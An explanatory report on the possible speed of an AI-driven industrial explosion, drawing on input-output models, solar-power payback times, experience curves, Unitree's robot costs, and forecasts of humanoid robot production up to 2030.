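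A fast-growing economy reaches the limits on its size much sooner. At today's rate of extraction, the world's 800 billion tonnes of identified iron ore would last more than three centuries. If extraction grew at 0.59 per year, it would last about nine years. Poorer rock contains more iron, with no barrier like copper's, but miners would have to start using it within a decade of extraction reaching today's scale. At the same growth rate, energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after about 12 doublings, or roughly 14 years.

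Binder expects production methods to change long before minerals run short, because AI workers would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings.

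## Faster growth through different production methods

Firms in a fully automated economy would have little reason to keep today's production methods, which were chosen when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. With robots and AI, labour would cost about 8 per cent of present wages. The interest rate would rise to match the growth rate, as in von Neumann's model. In an economy that doubles every year, tying up $100 in a machine for a year means giving up $100 in returns, compared with $5 at an interest rate of 5 per cent.

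The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy could grow if firms adapted to these prices using only methods that exist or once existed. Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68 per year, which assumes emergency utilization and includes construction lags and the cost of robots and computing.

### Adapting to cheap labour and expensive capital

Without human staff, firms need no offices, payroll departments or canteens. Binder went through every row of the input-output tables and removed whatever exists only for people. Office and commercial buildings account for the largest saving in capital, and office rent for the largest saving in yearly purchases. Some of the cuts are guesses, such as reducing the cost of factory buildings and vehicles by 10 per cent because they no longer need bathrooms and driver's cabs. All the cuts together raise the growth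 rate to 0.88 per year. Binder is rightly more confident in this change than in the other three, since it follows almost directly from full automation.

AI could also bring average plants closer to the best ones. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50 per cent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Part of this gap comes from location, pricing and measurement error, which better management cannot change. About a third of the variation comes from management, research, information technology and workers' education, all of which AI could plausibly improve. Binder therefore assumes that AI closes a third of the gap in manufacturing, a gain of about 12 per cent, and that the gain elsewhere is 10 per cent. The effect on growth is modest because half of the assumed gain saves only labour, which would be cheap anyway, though the split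 between labour and other inputs is uncertain.

High interest rates favour cheap equipment that wears out quickly. Suppose a firm can make a machine $100 cheaper by using thinner steel, but the thinner steel adds $10 a year in wear. At 5 per cent interest, spending $100 less saves $5 a year in interest, so the firm keeps the sturdier machine. At 100 per cent, it saves $100 a year, so the firm switches. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy will be a billion times larger by the time it wears out.

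Binder thinks a 10 per cent reduction in all capital requirements is probably a conservative assumption. A bolder version sets a separate limit on the reduction for each type of capital. Foundations and power lines, for example, cannot become much lighter, because foundations must bear the same load however long the building lasts and power lines must carry the same current. Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated these limits without using measurements. On its own, the bolder version would raise growth from 0.68 to just under 0.85 per year, with about half of the gain coming from cheaper buildings. Binder is unsure whether industry could achieve these reductions.

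Firms would also use more labour per machine where workers can do the machine's job, as they can for a conveyor belt but not for a furnace. Economists measure how easily firms can substitute labour for machines by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5, a twelvefold fall in the price of labour relative to machines raises labour per machine by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. In Binder's central case, half of all industries cut their plant per unit of output by more than half, and half more than double their robots and computing. Binder warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously, because the evidence comes from small changes in wages, whereas here the price of labour falls by more than 90 per cent.

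All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 per year, or 1.41 with the bolder limits on equipment. The economy would then double in about six months.

### Recipes from 1947

American industry used to be better suited to this kind of growth. Binder used tables from several years to calculate the growth rate that US production methods would allow if labour were free, and found that it has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed per unit of output. If workers cost almost nothing, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery is a better investment than one with five workers and far more machinery.

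In 1966, Hamburger and colleagues combined production methods from different years, using tables from 1919, 1929, 1939 and 1947. The best single year had an expansion factor of 2.39, and combining all four years raised it to 3.09. The fastest-growing economy used 1919 methods for minerals, metals and fuel, and 1947 methods for transport. But the tables left out capital and labour, so they could not show the main advantage of old methods, which is that they use less machinery.

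Binder's version treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as islands, each with its own production methods. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The islands can also trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium. A computer program finds the cheapest source for each traded good. Each island must supply its own construction and business services, so an aluminium smelter that uses 1972 methods also has to use 1972 builders and law firms.

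Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough to compare across at least some of these years. Comparisons in physical units, such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, are the most reliable, while the least reliable use inflation-adjusted sales, mostly to compare goods from 1987 and 2017. The program makes heavy industrial goods mainly by the oldest methods and most machinery by 1987 methods.

| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
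|---|---|---|
| Those of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and services for staff | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| With all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Old and new methods, most reliable comparisons only, without offices and services for staff | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Old and new methods, all comparisons, with better management and cheaper equipment as well | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

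Adding old recipes can never lower the calculated growth rate, because the program does not have to use them. But it also selects any recipe that looks cheap only because the data are wrong. If a 1987 machine tool does less work than a modern one and the inflation adjustment misses part of the difference, the program will select the 1987 tool. The rate of 1.12 largely avoids this problem, so it is much better supported than 1.84.

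Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. In the August 2026 summary of the argument, Binder uses a more cautious doubling time of roughly a year. All the rates in the table assume full reinvestment. With the consumption assumptions used earlier (η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.10), a rate of 1.28 falls to 0.79, and the doubling time rises from 6.5 months to almost 11.

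These rates also depend on fossil fuels. Without them, current types of solar farm would limit growth to 0.64 per year, so faster growth would require a different type.

### A solar farm that lasts one year

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder allows for decades of further engineering and asks how quickly a power system could reproduce itself. The energy needed to build one depends on the mass of its materials and the energy used to make each kilogram. The energy per kilogram is hard to reduce for bulk metals, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and decades of effort have barely improved on that. Binder therefore concentrates on reducing mass.

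Most of the mass of a present-day solar panel helps it survive decades outdoors. A panel that only has to last a year could be a plastic film, like the sheeting that farmers spread over soil, unrolled on the ground and fixed with steel staples. The film would contain two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One square metre would weigh about 100 grams, take 4.1 megajoules to make, and deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night. At that rate, it would take about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

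Storing and delivering the power takes much more energy than making the panels. The design includes 1,000 kilometres of aluminium power lines on steel towers. It also includes iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. They return only about 55 per cent of the electricity, but the ore costs almost nothing. In 10.4 days, the complete system generates as much energy as it took to build. If industry could make every material with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, this would take 3.4 days.

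A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in a week if its factories took no energy to build. Normally a factory's energy cost is spread over many years of output, but in an economy growing at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old. Suppose one step in the supply chain accounts for t days of the payback time, and its machines need b days to process as much energy as it took to build them. Including the machines raises the step's share from t to t(1 + bg). Adding up all the steps gives a total payback time, in days, of

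T = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. The system cannot grow faster than 1/T, so at the limit gT = 1, or

154g² + 10.4g = 1

The solution is a growth rate of g = 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Aluminium smelting, for example, accounts for 3 of the original 10.4 days, and a smelting cell needs 16 days to process as much energy as it contains. At this growth rate, the average cell is less than 19 days old, so smelting's share rises from 3 days to 5.5 days.

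Delays in processing materials and building factories add a few days to the doubling time, raising it to 16 days if all the factories are close together. Most materials take a day or two to process, while factories take two to five weeks to build, partly because furnace linings crack unless heated slowly. Even if materials spent 12 days in transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, the power system could still double in about a month.

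Parts of the design are unproven. Nobody makes this type of perovskite cell on a large scale, and researchers have tested a key battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, far short of a year. Claude also designed the factories, most of which are between one and six times lighter than their present-day equivalents. With today's factories, the system would take 32 days to double, little more than twice as long. At 100 terawatts, more than five times the power the world uses now, the panels would need more caesium and iodine than current reserves contain. Producers could extract iodine from seawater, and Binder expects that other designs could do without caesium.

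These doubling times apply only to the power system and the factories that supply it. An economy also has to make robots, vehicles and chips, which need longer supply chains and more complicated factories. Binder considers it plausible that producing these goods limits growth more tightly than the power system does, but finds the speed of that production hard to calculate from physics. As noted above, even if energy were free, the growth rate could reach only about 1.5 per year with the rest of industry using its present methods.

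### Does smaller mean faster?

The other industries might grow faster if their machines were smaller. If a cutting tool moves at the same speed in a small lathe as in a large one, it crosses a part one fifth as long in one fifth of the time. A machine shop reduced to a fifth of its size in every dimension would therefore copy itself five times as fast.

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* uses this argument to estimate how fast its "autofac" could replicate. A machinist would take about a year to build all the equipment in an ordinary machine shop, judging by the price of the tools and one machinist's opinion. Working day and night makes this four times as fast, clumsy robots make it half as fast, and small size makes it five times as fast:

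1 year × 1/4 × 2 × 1/5 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

A full-size shop with the same robots would take six months. The proposal is to multiply the small machines first and build larger ones only at the end.

Some equipment doesn't shrink well. Small furnaces lose heat too quickly, and small machines need proportionally larger electric motors. The plan therefore relies on full-size steel mills, each serving about 15,000 autofacs. Every autofac also needs about a kilogram of electronics, wire and other parts from outside, so a billion of them would need a million tonnes. Some readers expected these imported parts to be most of the difficulty. For a whole economy to double every five weeks, the steel mills and chip factories would have to double that fast too.

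Freitas and Merkle compared replication time with mass for 126 species and 9 artificial systems, some of them only proposals. They fitted this formula:

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

Here t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. A replicator 10,000 times as heavy takes ten times as long to replicate. The table compares the formula with the designers' figures, including those for the later autofac.

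| Design | Mass | Time from the formula | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Autofac | 50 kg | 18 months | 5 weeks |
| Auxon | 20 kg | 14 months | About 5 months |

The formula is wrong by a factor of three to ten for the probe, the lunar factory and the auxon, though Freitas and Merkle describe all three as close to the trend. They may look close on a chart that covers almost 20 orders of magnitude in size. The designers' figures are also not measurements.

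The pattern in living things may arise because branching networks, such as blood vessels, distribute energy and materials through the body. Freitas and Merkle say that nobody has established whether the same relation applies to machines. The relation clearly fails for a whole economy. The formula gives a replication time of more than 500 years for the mass of all the copper ever mined alone, about 800 million tonnes, but the world economy doubles within a few decades. An economy can add mills and power stations side by side, so its total mass is a poor guide to how fast it can grow.

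### What flies and rats show

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the maximum speed of an industrial explosion. Fruit flies become adults in about a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become about 200 flies in eight days. Rats, a more conservative comparison, can double their numbers in about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that anything so simple could build complex machines. They conclude that a robot population might eventually double in days or weeks.

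Fruit flies show that something with a brain, muscles and sense organs can reproduce within days, but they start with food that other organisms have made, much as an autofac starts with steel and electronics. Algae and cyanobacteria come closer to full closure, because they live on sunlight, carbon dioxide and minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. However, they do not have to smelt metal, build large rigid structures or send power across a continent. Davidson and Hadshar also acknowledge that flies may be unable to follow arbitrary instructions, which a machine would have to do to build whatever an economy needs.

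Under the solar design, doubling as fast as fruit flies do looks unrealistic for anything like present industry. Even with factories next to the panels and no batteries, so that work stops at night, the power system would need about nine days to double. The energy supply would allow a doubling time of six weeks, like that of rats. Binder does not rule out energy production that doubles in several days, but it would require advanced nanotechnology that uses power where it is generated and needs no long-distance transport.

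## Experience curves and the cost of robots

Firms can make machines cheaper by redesigning them, but they also tend to get better at making a product as they produce more of it. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage, about 20 per cent, each time the total number built doubles. If the machines in a closed loop followed the same rule, each doubling of the economy would take less time than the one before.

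### Wright's law

Let Z be cumulative output, meaning all the units ever made, and let c be the cost of one unit after correcting for inflation. Wright's law is then

c = c₀ (Z/Z₀)^(−b)

where c₀ is the cost when cumulative output is Z₀, and b is a constant for each product. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by a share 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. Wright's 20 per cent corresponds to b = 0.32.

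Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to make once factories have made 10,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20 per cent:

| Doublings | Cumulative output | Cost per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | $64,000 |
| 3 | 80,000 | $51,200 |
| 5 | 320,000 | $32,800 |
| 10 | 10.2 million | $10,700 |

The first doubling takes 10,000 more robots and lowers the unit cost by $20,000, while the tenth takes 5 million more and lowers it by about $2,700. Halving the cost takes 1/b doublings, or about three at this learning rate.

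### Experience or time?

Practice can lower costs, since workers and managers find quicker ways to do a job they repeat, but growing firms also buy more machinery, do more research and borrow ideas from other industries. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes how economists first credited experience for the rapid fall in the labour needed to build Liberty ships, American cargo vessels of the Second World War. Using better data, economists later found that most of the gain came from extra machinery. Saving labour by adding machinery would do little for an automated economy, where labour is cheap and machinery limits growth.

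Lower costs can also increase output, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. And some progress would happen however much an industry produced. Suppose inventions elsewhere cut a product's cost by 7 per cent a year, while its cumulative output doubles every three years for unrelated reasons. Cost then falls by 20 per cent per doubling, which fits Wright's law even though experience has contributed nothing. In general, if cost falls at a continuous rate m and cumulative output grows at a rate r, the data fit Wright's law with b = m/r.

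*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It fitted several formulas to the data up to a given year, then compared their forecasts with actual costs in later years. Wright's law forecast most accurately. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws made nearly the same predictions. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

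The two laws disagree when output suddenly speeds up, as it would in an industrial explosion. Wright's law then predicts that costs will fall faster, and Moore's law predicts no change. War production is a useful test because battlefield needs drove output up steeply and then down again. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked in September 1943, for example, but the labour needed per car continued to fall after production dropped. Lafond and his co-authors used three sets of American wartime data to separate the effect of experience from a steady trend over time:

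| Wartime data | Fall per doubling due to experience | Doublings needed to halve cost | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, mostly for aircraft | 14% | 5 | 33% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 9 | 54% |
| Total unit cost of over 500 products | 4% | 18 | 60% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. The contract-price estimate is fragile because the effect of experience disappears under some assumptions. For an automated economy, total-cost figures are more relevant than labour-hour figures, and they show much slower learning. The total-cost figures may understate what robot makers could achieve, because wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs.

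### The price of industrial arms

Industrial arms have the longest price record of any robot. *Robot orders rocket to an all time high* reports that robot prices were 40 per cent lower in 1999 than in 1990, a fall of 5.5 per cent a year, while speed and accuracy improved. According to figures from the research firm Interact Analysis, published in The Robot Report, makers' average revenue per arm fell from $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, a drop of 18 per cent, or about a third after inflation. Part of the fall came about because new brands accepted lower margins to win market share.

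The learning rate most often quoted for robots is about 50 per cent. Davidson and Hadshar take it from the investment firm ARK Invest and note that ARK provides no raw data. Asian Robotics Review repeats the figure and gives a hypothetical in which $31,000 arms sell for $11,000, less than half of the 2024 average.

A figure of 50 per cent is not absurd as a description of prices. Firms had sold about 1,020,000 industrial robots by the end of 1998, according to an estimate by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, and a UN commission in *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*. If sales since then followed the growth trend that Denain and Rivière give for recent years, cumulative output takes almost nine years to double. Prices that fall by 5.5 per cent a year drop by 40 per cent in nine years.

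But such a high rate could arise almost entirely because output grew slowly. Nine years of progress in electronics and computing would make robots cheaper even if robot makers learned nothing. If output doubled every year, outside progress at the same pace would cut the price by only 5.5 per cent per doubling. A 50 per cent learning rate from this market is therefore a poor guide to an economy that grows many times faster. Outside progress could speed up if AI did the research, but robot output would not be the cause.

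Robot quality may also be improving more slowly than it once did. *Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues) compared Japanese robot prices from 1990 to 2018 with and without adjusting for quality, and found that quality improvement had slowed significantly in the last decade of that period.

### What Unitree's robots cost to make

Price data cannot separate learning from changes in profit, but company accounts can. The Chinese firm Unitree sells about 40 per cent of the world's quadrupeds (four-legged robots) and also makes humanoids. Unitree's prospectus (2026) gives sales and total costs, from which we can work out the average cost of a robot:

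| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrupeds sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Average cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Average cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 per cent in two years, but the average cost of making one fell by only 16 per cent. Most of the price cut came out of Unitree's gross margin, which fell from 88 to 63 per cent of the price. Buyers had also paid extra for the five robots sold in 2023 because they were rare. The fall in cost is partly due to a change of product, since in 2024 Unitree introduced the G1, which is smaller than its first humanoid and cheaper to make.

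From 2024 to 2025 the cost of a humanoid robot fell by 23 per cent while cumulative sales rose more than thirteenfold, so the cost fell by about 7 per cent with each doubling of cumulative sales. However, humanoids share parts with quadrupeds, so some of the relevant experience came from making quadrupeds earlier. If both kinds of robot are treated as one product, with sales counted from 2022, the fall is about 15 per cent per doubling.

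Quadrupeds give better evidence of learning. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold 2,403 of them in 2022. Counting from that year, cumulative sales doubled 2.7 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the cost of making a quadruped fell by 39 per cent, or about 17 per cent per doubling. Prices fell by only 8 per cent per doubling because Unitree's margin on quadrupeds grew. This estimate covers one company over two years, and cheaper models account for some of the fall. The entry-level Go2, which took a larger share of sales in 2024, launched at 9,997 yuan in 2023. Its predecessor cost 16,000 yuan in 2021, according to a teaching case from the China Management Case-Sharing Center.

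Cheap assembly labour explains little of this. Direct labour fell from 14 per cent of Unitree's costs in 2023 to 8 per cent in 2025, while materials rose from 73 to 82 per cent. Fully automating Unitree's own factory would therefore save at most 8 per cent, although the cost of materials also includes suppliers' wages. Zheng (2026) reports in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* that Unitree's finance chief credits better production methods and cheaper purchasing. Cheaper purchasing does not always come from learning. Denain and Rivière note, for example, that Chinese makers of gear reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints, accept lower margins than their Japanese rivals.

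Unitree's cheapest humanoid, the R1 Air, starts at 29,900 yuan ($4,300), while comparable foreign models cost from $30,000 to over $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. The average Unitree humanoid of 2025 cost about $9,000 to make, less than the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a robot body. But Binder also assumes that each robot does the work of four people, and Denain and Rivière point out that most current humanoids can do little useful work. More capable hands would need more parts. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers did the same, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

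### How learning could speed up growth

Halving the cost of machines lets the same resources build twice as many, so the growth rate doubles if wear is ignored. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost to halve after every 1 to 5 doublings in the number of robots. They base this range on experience curves for other industries, including 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. Their figure for the whole economy, 3 doublings, comes from a study that counts research spending instead of units produced, so it applies only if research spending doubles whenever the number of robots does.

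Let K be the stock of machines, relative to a starting value of 1, and let g₀ be the initial growth rate. Assume that cumulative output grows in proportion to the stock. If cost halves with every n doublings, the growth rate is g₀K^(1/n), so

dK/dt = g₀ K^(1+1/n)

Moving K to one side and integrating from the start to time t gives

n (1 − K^(−1/n)) = g₀t

or

K = (1 − g₀t/n)^(−n)

The expression in brackets reaches zero when t = n/g₀, and K becomes infinite. If the stock initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year, g₀ is 0.693. With n = 3, this happens after 3/0.693, or about 4.3 years. The stock reaches 8 times its original size after 2.2 years, when the doubling time has fallen to six months, and 64 times after 3.2 years, when the doubling time is three months.

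| Doublings needed to halve cost (n) | Learning rate | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time until growth is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 21% | 3.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 13% | 5.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 18 | 4% | 8.3 years | 26 years |
| No learning | 0% | 10 years | Never |

The row for 18 doublings uses the wartime estimate for total unit cost. Learning at that speed would shorten a thousandfold expansion by less than two years.

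### Less than a second

Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves to check whether robots could reach doubling times of days or weeks before the Earth ran out of room for them. If robots ran on 100 watts, as human bodies do, 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them. People have made fewer than 10⁵ humanoids, so output could rise by nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings. This growth would shorten an initial doubling time of one year to a few days if cost halves every five doublings, a few hours if it halves every three, and less than a second if it halves with each one.

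The last figure comes to 0.03 seconds, in which a robot arm moving at two metres per second travels six centimetres. Wright's law allows this because the formula has no lower limit on cost and does not model any physical process. But the figure is a very long extrapolation. When Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to project the cost of solar electricity in 2030, their estimates ranged from 0.4 to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way after only seven doublings at the growth rate of the time.

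Even a small cost that cannot fall keeps the growth rate from becoming infinite. Learning can't keep halving the energy used to smelt metals, for example, because the best plants are already not far above the thermodynamic minimum. If a tenth of the initial cost of new machines cannot fall, the growth rate can never exceed ten times its initial value, and the doubling time can never drop below five weeks.

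Construction lags have a similar effect. The earlier formula for lags depends on productivity only through its logarithm, so with a half-year lag, machines a billion times cheaper would bring the doubling time down to about a week rather than to a fraction of a second. Learning might also shorten the lag, but not to zero.

The most important limit in the early years is that robots are a small part of the loop, so even free robots and computing would barely shorten the economy's doubling time. Faster growth also requires cheaper buildings, machine tools and metals. Suppose half the cost of new capital falls by 50% with every doubling, while the other half takes ten doublings to fall that much. After ten doublings, the first half costs about a thousandth of what it did, but the growth rate is only four times as high. Davidson and Hadshar call this one big uncertainty in their calculation.

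Despite these limits, learning could still bring a useful gain during the first few doublings. If cost halves every three doublings, the growth rate would double after three. At the wartime learning rate for total unit cost, it would rise by only 12 per cent.

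## How fast robot production can be raised

If AI learned tomorrow to do most manual work, developers could send the software to every robot in the world within days. Building enough bodies for it to control would take years. In their April 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate how fast output could rise if human engineers, managers and workers did the building. They start from production in 2025:

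| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Industrial arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the humanoid trend continued, factories would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière give this extrapolation little weight. A firm can go from making 500 robots to 1,000 by expanding its workshop, but going from 500,000 to a million takes new factories and suppliers. Also, most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, and their demand is a poor guide to how many factory owners would buy. However, makers still have easy gains ahead because they have so far invested little in automated production lines.

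### From an empty site to a working line

To set up a new factory, engineers put up a building, install the machines, check that each one works accurately enough (qualification), and adjust the process until the line produces working robots. Denain and Rivière think that with unlimited money this would take six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 months is usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Their best precedent is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, though Binder gives a shorter figure of 168 days. Western firms can save time by converting car plants. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

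A factory can start production long before it produces in volume. Tesla planned to replace a car line in Fremont, California, with one for its Optimus humanoid robot in about four months, but Electrek points out that Tesla's Cybertruck took more than a year to get from first production to meaningful volume. Tesla already knew how to build vehicles, so six to nine months to reach volume is optimistic for a new kind of robot, though reasonable for a second factory making a proven one.

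Denain and Rivière estimate floor space from RoboFab, a factory of the American firm Agility with 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles. Ten million humanoids a year would then need about 110 million square feet (10 square kilometres), or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The car comparison supports this figure better than RoboFab does, because RoboFab now makes only 150 to 500 robots a year.

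Building those 20 factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000, most of whom could train during construction. The estimate for running them looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect large factories to need fewer people per robot, but the factories would have to need about one seventh as many to fit the range. China could find 800,000 workers if they were needed.

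### The parts that run out first

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a robot's knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy leg. A reducer is a gearbox that trades speed for torque. If a motor turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre, a 50-to-1 reducer makes the joint turn 60 times a minute with almost 50 newton-metres. The gears must fit closely, because a tenth of a degree of play at the hip moves the foot by more than a millimetre.

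A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. Denain and Rivière's reference design uses six planetary reducers, for joints that bear heavy loads, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers of the necessary precision each year. Either number is enough for 500,000 humanoids:

| Part | Humanoids per year if robots took the whole world supply |
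|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (for wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,500,000 |

The real ceilings are lower because other industries also buy these parts, although Denain and Rivière probably missed some producers outside the reducer industry, which would raise them. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not limit production. For example, a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of the cameras made each year.

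The limit that reducer supply sets on robot production can rise fairly quickly, because reducer makers, unlike chipmakers, work to tolerances of micrometres and need no clean rooms. Reducer makers' current plans imply twice today's output by 2028 and four times by 2030. Denain and Rivière think 10 to 30 times today's output is plausible if demand surges.

### The range for the end of 2030

In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, robots become able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, when factories are making humanoids at a rate of about 200,000 a year. Judging only by wars and other past surges in demand, the rate could reach 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030. Their estimate from factories and parts is lower, because new plants would take up much of 2028 and leave only about two years of fast growth:

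| Humanoids per year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on schedule |
| More than 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

The middle row depends on what else uses reducers. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year, and their ceilings imply that each uses four planetary reducers. Building these and 5 to 10 million humanoids would take 62 to 120 million planetary reducers a year, or 21 to 40 times present output. The 10- to 30-fold expansion that Denain and Rivière consider plausible would cover the lower half of that range but not the upper half, where makers would have to choose between the two kinds of robot or redesign them.

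Without such a breakthrough, forecasters expect far lower production. The market-research firm IDC (2026) forecasts about 510,000 humanoids in 2030, close to what today's reducer factories could supply.

### What the makers did in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids exist. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), while IDC counted more than 18,000. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts from 19,100 to over 30,000, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the number above 40,000. Many counts rely on what companies report, and counters may also differ over whether a robot on wheels is a humanoid.

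Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports another 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, more than three times as many as in 2025. At that rate output doubles about every seven months, so the trend that Denain and Rivière distrusted has nearly held for another year. If it continues, output would reach the present reducer ceiling in 2028.

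Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) gives each maker's share of the third quarter, from which we can estimate its shipments:

| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Over 5,000 | 9,700 | About 4,600 |
| Unitree | 5,215 | Over 7,000 | About 4,200 |
| UBTECH | – | About 1,000 | About 3,200 |

AgiBot, based in Shanghai, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By the end of September it had shipped about 14,300 humanoids, and its quarterly shipments had stopped growing after June. To reach even 40,000, it would have to ship more than five times as many in the fourth quarter as in the third, so it will almost certainly miss the target unless the target includes other kinds of robot. Global Times' *Humanoid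 robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives the company's own total of 20,000 humanoids produced by September, which is consistent with these figures.

Unitree's production and sales don't match so well. The company had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). It sold about 12,600 from 2023 to the end of June, and six more weeks at the third-quarter pace would add roughly 2,000. The remaining 3,400 or so may be unsold stock or robots that Unitree kept.

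UBTECH accounts for about half of the industry's growth between the first half of the year and the third quarter. It raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory robot, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It may well reach 5,000 humanoids, but its recent shipments may include a new series for reception and guidance work, so they don't show how many Walkers it has delivered.

Tesla has missed its targets by the widest margin. Elon Musk said in January 2025 that the company would build 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Sun (2025) reported another Tesla plan, for 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026. Electrek (2026) found no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds by the end of 2025. In a July 2026 filing, Tesla said it had begun construction for Optimus at Fremont and expected production later that year. Hu (2026) reports a planned capacity of 1 million robots a year at Fremont and 10 million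 at a second line in Texas, due to start in about summer 2027. At full capacity, the Texas line alone would match the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for world production. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, Musk warned that output would stay low for a long time at first, because no supply chain exists for the robot's parts.

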